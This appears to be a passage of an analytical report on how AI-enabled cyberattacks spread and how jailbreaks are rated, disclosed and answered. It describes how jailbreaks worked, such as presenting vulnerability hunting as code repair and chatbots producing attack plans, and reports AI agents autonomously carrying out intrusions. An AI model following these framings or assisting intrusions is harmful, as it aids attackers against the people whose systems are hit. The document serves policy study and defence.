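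FAR.AI's leaderboard is indirect evidence of how far public knowledge goes. Techniques that were mostly public were not enough to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a technique that does work on the best-defended models is more likely to be new, private or expensive to run. Many attackers don't need such a technique, though. The operators that Talos studied mostly just claimed to have permission, which takes almost no learning.

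Scaffolds have spread more openly. Anthropic reports that free agent tools for offensive security reproduce much of the scaffolding from the November 2025 campaign. The hacktivist and the criminal who attacked AI companies both used such tools, while other groups built their own. Security testers use this kind of software lawfully, so its availability alone is not a sign of crime, and removing it would also hurt defenders.

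Downloading a free scaffold saves an attacker much of the work that Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the hardest part of the GTG-1002 operation, though it may not save all of it. ARC Prize's puzzle tests showed that the same model can perform very differently in two scaffolds, so someone with a mediocre one could get much less out of a model than an expert would.

Scaffolds can also pass some of their builder's skill to other people. In several propaganda operations that Anthropic investigated, operators wrote their methods into instruction files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The people producing the content did not have to coordinate or even know one another. One operator was building a course to teach the workflow to others. A clumsy article does less damage to a propaganda operation than a clumsy intrusion does to a hacking operation, but operators in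 either field can share instruction files.

### Stolen and resold access

A company that builds a product on a commercial model gets an API key, a secret string of characters that lets its software send requests billed to its account. Anthropic found that several criminal groups now break into systems solely to steal these keys and login sessions. The groups often sell what they steal to brokers, who supply resellers offering cheap access to AI models. The resellers use up one set of stolen keys and move on to the next.

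A thief can sell a key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, or use it to disguise their activity as the owner's. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist also used stolen keys, and the requests blended in with those from the legitimate owners.

Stolen keys make bans less effective because they give banned users a ready supply of other accounts. Banning an account whose key was stolen also hurts the AI company, because it cuts off a paying customer who may not know about the theft.

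A thief with a stolen key, however, faces the same safety training and classifiers as the customer and still has to get past them. The key also gives access only to the models that the customer can use. The criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model stole keys from an AI vendor but never reached the model.

Buyers in this market also can't be sure what they are getting. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. A beginner could get a weaker model and have their own account stolen. Anthropic's cases show that stolen access works for people who know how to get it, but they are poor evidence of how easily a novice could get it.

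### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Attackers don't need stolen access to use an open-weight model, so it matters how long they have to wait for a good one. Researchers measure this lag by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of a closed model that scored similarly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives an earlier figure and a newer one for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute has also published estimates, including one in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that relies on outside data.

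| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| AISI | December 2025 | Overall ability | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber index, one Chinese model | 6 to 7 months |

When closed models improve in a burst, open models can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker. In Epoch AI's May data, a four-month lag corresponded to eight index points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

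AISI's July figure covers two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

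AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. They may still better indicate the lag for beginners, who would need the agent to carry out the whole attack. Experienced intruders can plan the attack themselves and use the model for individual tasks, where the lag is shorter. Experienced intruders, who could do the most with an open-weight model, may therefore get a useful one before beginners do.

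The gap on AISI's tests had narrowed to six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It is less clear whether the gap kept narrowing. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

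Other tests suggest that such figures have a margin of error of at least a few months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, four months behind, but level with GPT-5.2 overall, six months behind. Epoch AI's figures instead suggest that open models as a group are further behind in hacking than overall.

The lag could also be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private tests, which developers cannot train for as easily. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four-month estimate nearly eight months. However, some companies that host open models run them badly, which makes the models look weaker on the private tests. AISI made no special effort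 to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The gap on the hardest tasks can also be larger than an average suggests. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on turning known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models and failed at the most difficult levels.

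Of the two Chinese models, Kimi K3 assisted with offensive operations without objecting, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow an agent to develop attacks. CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks better than some other Chinese open models, but this offers little protection where a direct request works without a jailbreak.

Someone without a server has to rent computing power or wait longer for a capable model that runs on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year. If that still holds, a hobbyist using only a home computer is up to 12 months behind.

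These delays depend partly on what a few companies decide to publish. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the parameters of its next model, GLM-5.3, while it did further safety work. The lag would grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing, but one unusually generous release could remove most of it at once.

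### What the same job costs later

Models also get cheaper to use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal business can already afford that, though a teenager might not be able to.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly such a bill might fall. They multiplied the price of each token by the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, then compared models with similar scores between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that rate continued, a job that costs $1,000 now would cost $100 to $200 after one year and $10 to $40 after two.

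| Assumed fall in cost | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 5 times a year | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| 40 per cent a year | $1,000 | $600 | $360 |

The last row uses a much slower rate of price decline, taken from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a price index by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval roughly 10 to 59 per cent). It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. An attacker pays for completed tasks, and Zhu's data do not establish any decline in their price.

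Much of the difference arises because Zhu measures prices across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the cheapest ways to get a given score. An attacker has no reason to pay the market average, so the faster rate is probably more relevant here. Gundlach and colleagues also account for the extra tokens that newer models use, which are one common reason why a lower token price might not make a task cheaper.

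Zhu's result for completed tasks is also weak evidence against a decline. It uses token counts that another company measured once, in the summer of 2026, and applies them to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman (2026) estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their work. Zhu says the data cannot test their estimate.

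The fast estimate has weaknesses too. Gundlach and colleagues used tests of science, mathematics and programming, not hacking, and had only 21 data points for programming. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better methods. At that rate, the $1,000 job would still cost about $111 after two years.

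There are only a few cost comparisons for hacking. On tasks easy enough for both models to solve every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 with GLM-5.2, released four months later. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These differences fit a fast decline in cost better than a slow one, but they are based on list prices and easy tasks.

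Even a steep fall in the price of model use lowers the total cost of an operation only so far if other costs stay the same. Suppose an operation needs $1,000 of model use and another $1,000 for servers and an experienced person's time. After two years at the faster rates, the total would be $1,010 to $1,040, a fall of almost half, and further drops in the price of model use would barely reduce it. An attacker with a stolen key already pays almost nothing for model use.

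### Arguments for fast and slow spread

The argument for fast spread is that most of what an attacker needs is now software or a service. People can copy a scaffold for free, steal access, or wait a few months for an open-weight model. If better models also make fewer mistakes, users need less skill to catch them.

Lower costs can also create new attackers by making attacks profitable for people who already had the ability to carry them out. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in $1,000. It brings in $50 on average, so it loses money at $200 per attempt but makes a profit at $40.

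The best arguments for slow spread come from studies of older military technology. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies operate them. Suicide attacks cost very little, but many established militant groups still did not adopt them, partly because doing so would have disrupted the way they worked, while newer groups had less to change.

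Max Smeets applied similar reasoning to hacking in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why so few states have built effective military cyber forces. Such a force needs people, ways to exploit flaws, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that holds these together. Smeets particularly emphasises people. Besides hackers, a force needs staff who can run the servers, understand the target, translate the material collected and decide whether an operation is worth the risk. A state that buys the software still lacks most of what it needs.

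Part of the difficulty is tacit skill, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The novices' preference for YouTube in the laboratory trial may be a sign of this. In hacking, tacit skill includes sensing that a result is too good to be true, or that a quiet network is being watched. A newcomer may take years to develop that sense, even though downloading a scaffold takes only minutes.

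### Whether agents replace the organisation

Horowitz and Smeets wrote before agents could do much of this work, so software might now supply some of what they thought required an organisation. Anthropic's cases include examples of most items on Smeets's list. The Russian-linked operator's agents set up servers, sent deceptive emails and rebuilt malware. The Chinese-speaking team used agents to search for new flaws, and its files recorded targets and progress so that work could resume where it had stopped. Another 13 agents collected public material about foreign militaries and governments on a schedule, which an intelligence service might assign to junior analysts.

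People still made the main decisions in these cases and carried out some of the intrusions themselves. The Chinese-speaking team's agents examined organisations around the world, but Anthropic found that the operators' hands-on work was mostly against victims in China. This could mean that the agents did more to widen the search for targets than to replace human intruders, although the operators may have preferred targets whose language they could read.

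The amount of organisation an attacker needs also depends on the aim. A military force may have to disable a particular air-defence system on a particular night, without being discovered beforehand. A hacktivist can attack 42 political organisations and be satisfied with succeeding against 14. Agents seem to replace far more of the organisation for the hacktivist, who can fail often and choose whichever victims turn out to be weak. They are less useful to a terrorist group that wants to shut down one well-defended power station.

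Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that if agents reduce both the money and the organisational effort required, small groups with no established procedures will adopt them quickly, possibly sooner than large bureaucracies. Smeets's argument holds up better for difficult, specific targets. One person with agents can now do some things that used to require a team, but neither framework supports the claim that everyone will soon have the abilities of a state intelligence service.

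### Wider access and the leaders' advantage

A capability can reach more people while those who had it first move further ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains this through the cost of training a model. Better chips and methods lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance each year. For example, training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

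Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more capability for the same money. If a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls tenfold each year, a company with $1 million can afford it after two years. By then, a leading developer spending $1 billion gets what would have cost $100 billion at the start.

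Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching a fixed score became much cheaper, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Waiting therefore makes last year's abilities cheaper for an attacker, but not the newest ones.

Most attackers don't train their own models, so they don't have to wait for training to become affordable. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that paid access and published parameters let people skip that expense. When a leading developer publishes a model, anyone can download it, so the company with $1 million in the example would not have to wait two years.

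The leading developers' advantage matters for safety because they can share it with defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A defender with a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before attackers with weaker models discover it. This is why AISI describes the lag between leading models and open-weight models as preparation time.

Preparation time protects defenders only if they install fixes before it runs out. Suppose a software company finds a flaw on the day a strong closed model comes out and fixes it in two months, and a hospital takes another six months to install the update. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after four to seven months, the hospital is exposed for one to four months. Publishing the fix can also make things worse for users who are slow to install it, since in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, published fixes were the starting point for attacks.

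The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about who benefits more from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. His example is a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both have a point, because a good defence can be copied as easily as a good attack, but the hospital's staff still have to install it.

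The leaders' advantage also shrinks at what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, where more ability stops being useful. If last year's model can already write a convincing fraudulent email, a better one adds little, and everybody catches up. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a far better model could not find a cure in time. The lead probably helps most in software, where a defender can remove a flaw completely, provided users install the fix.

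### What official assessments expect

British intelligence assessments have predicted wider access since before AI agents were very useful. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would lower the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC*. It expected them to get better at gaining access to systems and gathering information. The 2026 cases go further, because agents also carried out later stages of intrusions.

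The NCSC updated its outlook in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC judges that attackers are "almost certainly" already using AI to support their existing methods, and that this is "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027. British assessors use "almost certainly" for probabilities of at least 95 per cent and "highly likely" for about 80 to 90 per cent. The assessment draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all of its evidence.

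The NCSC also warned of a growing divide between organisations that keep up with AI-assisted attacks and those that do not. This warning may be the most useful part of the outlook because it doesn't depend on novices becoming experts. If attacks only become cheaper and more frequent, organisations that are slow to install updates and have no security staff will suffer first.

Newer official studies mostly evaluate particular models. AISI's July study concluded that defenders have little time to prepare, and its joint test with CAISI found that a stronger open model had no effective safeguards against this kind of use. Even after AISI's Zero Energy results in December, the NCSC cautioned against assuming that AI could break into any well-protected organisation. These findings are compatible if access is spreading quickly to attackers who look for weak targets, but they do not show how many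 such attackers there are.

### Ten months between two disclosures

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used largely autonomous agents. In September 2026, it wrote that the same way of working had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". These reports are ten months apart, but the techniques may not have taken ten months to spread from a state to criminals and hacktivists.

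But those are publication dates. The interval between them combines the spread itself with the time Anthropic took to detect, investigate and report each case:

time between disclosures = time between first uses + difference in reporting delays

Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 about two months before disclosing it. The hacktivist was active in spring 2026, four to six months before the September report. Correcting for these delays reduces the interval between the two cases from ten months to between six and eight. This estimate includes only activity that Anthropic noticed, and either actor could have started earlier or used another company's model first.

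The order of events is also uncertain. In August 2025, before it detected GTG-1002, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. A person directed that campaign more closely than GTG-1002's, but the earlier case still makes it hard to argue that criminals learned to use agents from a state group. Some of the activity in the September report may also have begun before the November disclosure, since Anthropic was already disrupting it in December.

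A later case can also resemble an earlier one without anybody copying it. Anthropic says its cases were unconnected. Two attackers who download the same public scaffold will work in similar ways, and so may two who independently discover what a new model can do. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February, which gave all its customers a more capable agent at about the same time. Investigators would need to find code, instruction files or distinctive mistakes that came from GTG-1002 to establish copying.

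The explanation for the spread affects what would slow it. If criminals copied the state group, companies could help by publishing less about how such campaigns work. If they used public tools and better models, publishing less would achieve little, and the safeguards on each new model would matter more. Public tools are the more likely explanation for the hacktivist and the criminal who attacked AI companies, because Anthropic found both using them.

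Even if the dates were exact, they would also be weak evidence about ordinary criminals, because they mark when the earliest known members of each group began to work this way. Early adopters are often unusually skilled or determined.

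## How companies and governments rate and answer a jailbreak

A company that learns of a new jailbreak has to judge how much harm it could do and how soon others could use it. In June 2026 the US government judged a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 very differently from Anthropic, the model's developer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government, private and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company also required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study any successful jailbreak.

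Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities by presenting the work as ordinary code repair. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and sent Anthropic an export-control order, which arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

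CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not tell who was foreign. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a jailbreak. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign hospital's security team.

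On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Customers had been without it for 19 days, after using it for three.

### Whether the order was justified

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt essentially all new releases, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them. The trade publication Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it acknowledged that it knew few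 specifics.

These tests show that the output in Amazon's report gave little or no uplift. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because tests on easy vulnerabilities cannot measure how much of a strong model's ability a jailbreak unlocks. Testers would have to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from such a test.

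Anthropic's description of the jailbreak also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities, and on 30 June it added the exploit code. It called all of this routine defensive work. But in July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which puts exploit development under high-risk dual use. So at least one output seems to have been the kind the safeguards were supposed to stop, even if weaker models could produce it too.

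The government's reasoning is harder to assess because it issued the order without a detailed explanation. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Techzine links the alarm to a remark that the National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into classified systems in hours instead of weeks, but considers the resulting fears unjustified for now.

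The best case for the order is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Amazon's researchers had bypassed part of the protection within three days of release, and officials could not know that evening whether somebody would bypass the rest. Because a successful attack on a power grid could not be reversed, they had reason to order a suspension, which they could lift later.

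This supports a short pause for testing better than one of 18 days. If officials feared the technique Amazon had found, the comparison with weaker models removed much of the reason for the order. A classifier trained against that technique also did little to address any fear that someone would find a broader one. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, government testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. Officials may have had classified evidence that changes this assessment.

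For future releases, Anthropic offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. It also accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Techzine reports that OpenAI chose a staggered release for GPT-5.6, apparently in response to the case.

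### Two scales for rating severity

Companies already have a common severity scale for software vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need one too, because nobody will ever fully solve the problem and organisations have to decide which cases to deal with first. Some specialists already have their own scoring systems. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, for example, describes one based on severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

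Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework and invited comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Both scales cover only cybersecurity.

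| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest when the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | 0 for no gain over existing tools, 3 when the model can do about as much as it could without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | Zero if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
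| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher when the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 when an expert has to steer, 3 when a novice can launch an automated attack |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero for months of specialist work or a confidential report, full marks for a public technique | 0 for great expense or special access, 3 when anyone can look it up |

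Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The levels are roughly logarithmic, so each is several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale resembles multiplying the underlying factors:

log(risk) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

Adding scores stops resembling multiplication when a score is zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero while adding zero changes nothing. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that ends the scoring and sets the level at CJS-0 if capability gain is zero.

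A sum can also let minor factors outweigh a major one. If each score runs from 0 to 4, a public, easy and broad technique that helps attackers only slightly gets 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a narrow, private and difficult one that gives expert-level help gets 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. The first may well deserve the higher rating if thousands of people would use it, but not if the second exposes a critical flaw in software that hospitals and banks depend on. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level but never lower it. They can raise it in such a case, when no fix is likely soon, or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it worse.

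The Forum instead groups its first two scores as severity and the last two as likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go, so a technique that adds little to attackers' capabilities cannot get a high rating just because it is easy and public.

### How the scales estimate spread

The last two scores on each scale estimate how quickly a jailbreak could become a real attack. In simplified form:

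time until others can attack = time to obtain the technique + time to turn it into a working attack

Discoverability covers the time it takes to find a technique, and ease of weaponization covers the time it takes to use it. If somebody posts a technique online and it works on the first try, the whole delay could be a few hours. If finding it takes a specialist three months and using it takes another week of skilled prompting, a company has much more time to respond. But both scores mainly concern the technique and the skill with language models it requires, so a beginner without a scaffold or hacking experience could take much longer.

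A technique's discoverability score can also change suddenly. Anthropic gives a technique zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest score once it is public. The zero is provisional, because someone else may already have found the technique and told nobody. A company that waits for the score to rise before fixing the problem may act too late.

### A baseline that moves

Both scales measure capability gain against whatever tools attackers already have:

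capability gain = what the jailbroken model makes possible − what the best available alternative makes possible

Anthropic applies this to the Log4Shell flaw in three hypothetical cases. In the two set in December 2021, the alternative offers no way to find the flaw, so the whole discovery counts as the jailbreak's gain and the rating is severe. In the case set today, scanners can already do everything the jailbreak enables, so it scores zero even if it is public and takes no skill to use.

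By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak that led to the suspension would also be rated informational, because weaker models could produce everything in the report. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute. The rule behind it is still sensible, because a developer with limited staff should first fix jailbreaks that give attackers something new.

The rule is less useful to a government that wants to know how exposed a country is. If an open-weight model matches a closed model a few months later, the rating of the closed model's jailbreak could fall to zero even as the danger to a hospital increases.

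Companies could also use one another's weaknesses to excuse their own. If the same jailbreak works on two companies' equally capable models, each company could claim that its own failure gives attackers nothing they could not get from the other model. On 12 June Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing Fable 5 with models that found the flaws without any bypass. A shared scale should require that comparison.

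The Forum's highest score for capability gain may need clarification too. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a jailbreak gets 3 when the model can do about as much as it could without safeguards, and 0 when it offers no gain over existing tools. Its example of no gain is using a jailbroken model to flood a website with traffic, which attackers can already pay others to do. A complete jailbreak of a weak model meets both descriptions. The 0 presumably takes precedence, since the scale is meant to measure new danger.

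### Who writes the scale and who uses it

Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, though Tom's Hardware has no confirmation that the company helped write the Forum's version. Techzine had earlier criticised Anthropic's project as an attempt to write rules for the whole industry, which could lock in its own approach, and noted that OpenAI was missing from the named partners. The Forum's version partly answers this criticism, because OpenAI is a member. It doesn't answer Techzine's other objection, that Chinese developers of open-weight models have no obligation to follow an American scale.

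Neither scale measures how much legitimate work a fix would interrupt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says firms must weigh the benefits their models offer defenders, because many cyber capabilities are dual use. A severity rating can help a company decide how urgently to act, but the company must judge separately whether to block one technique or a whole class of work.

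A common scale would also help governments treat similar cases alike. In November, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published a covert test of four leading chatbots. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four at first refused to help plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. After investigators used familiar types of jailbreak, each produced a plan in under 12 hours. The GAO did not reveal which company's chatbot produced which plan.

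The investigators used consumer models from the spring. The GAO called the resulting plans viable, but nobody carried them out. The published account gives no comparison with plans made without a chatbot, so it does not establish uplift. Even so, the response contrasts sharply with the one in June, when the government restricted Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak within days of its release. The GAO's findings instead led Senator Maggie Hassan to promise a hearing and possible mandatory testing before release. Different parts of government responded in the two cases, which is one more reason to have a shared standard.

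### What each response can stop

A rating is useful only if somebody can act on it. The main responses to a jailbreak stop different things, and most work only while the developer still controls the model.

| Response | What it can stop | What gets past it | Effect on a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Requests that resemble known misuse | New techniques and requests that look legitimate | None if the user leaves them out |
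| Verified access | Anonymous use of the riskiest abilities | Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders | None |
| Account bans | Repeated attempts from one account | New or stolen accounts | None |
| Sharing between developers | Reuse of a technique on several companies' models | Companies that do not act on what they learn | Can improve only later releases |
| Protected disclosure | Weaknesses that honest researchers find first | Techniques that finders keep or sell | Can improve only later releases |
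| Patching and hardening | Attacks that need a known flaw or a weak login | Unknown flaws and deceived employees | Works whichever model the attacker uses |

Classifiers are the quickest of these to update. Anthropic had one ready for Amazon's technique in under three weeks, but a classifier's success against one technique does not predict how well it will stop the next. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that monitor a model's internal signals and can block its tool calls, which could be especially useful with agents.

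Verified access helps when a classifier can't tell an honest request from a criminal one. Anthropic plans to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit that work to known good actors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who want help with exploit development are criminals. If an identity check admits 95 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the criminals, it lets in 855 honest people and 5 criminals. The criminal share falls from 10 to about 0.6 per cent.

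The same check turns away 45 honest applicants, probably including independent researchers and small firms with few credentials. It also has to continue after approval, because a verified account's privileges make it more useful to an attacker who steals it than an ordinary account.

Account bans limit repeated jailbreak attempts, but a determined organisation can set up many accounts in advance. Techzine mentions an allegation that people at the Chinese company Alibaba collected tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities. A banned user can also move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

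Sharing information between companies is supposed to reduce these differences. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement between its members to share information on vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Sixteen months later, FAR.AI could still produce universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro with known types of attack, although Google DeepMind is a member. Companies evidently also need to invest in stopping the attacks they know about.

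### Reporting a jailbreak safely

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers often have no good way to report a jailbreak to the company that could fix it. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he got only an automated reply.

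OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. The agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another company that has the same problem. The companies grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to mark down findings that would embarrass them.

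Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a reporting programme is the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They suggest that companies may also ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue them later. This motive is plausible, but they do not show that it explains any particular case in which a company ignored a report.

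After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a better channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, report the same technique to other companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But it offers no payment and does not cover biological or chemical weapons, where a mistake could kill more people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains the difference in treatment better than the severity of the risks does.

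They want every major developer to accept reports all year and publish its grading criteria. Confidentiality agreements would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, warn all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each company took to respond.

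Their model is CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to the same system, though it still depends on the companies' cooperation.

A software update can remove a flaw completely, but a new classifier may stop one version of a jailbreak and miss a close variant, so publishing even a general description after the deadline carries some risk. Secrecy doesn't remove that risk, because other people can find the same technique. An independent clearinghouse could at least judge each case without a commercial interest in calling it minor. Gleave also has a stake in what he advocates, because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

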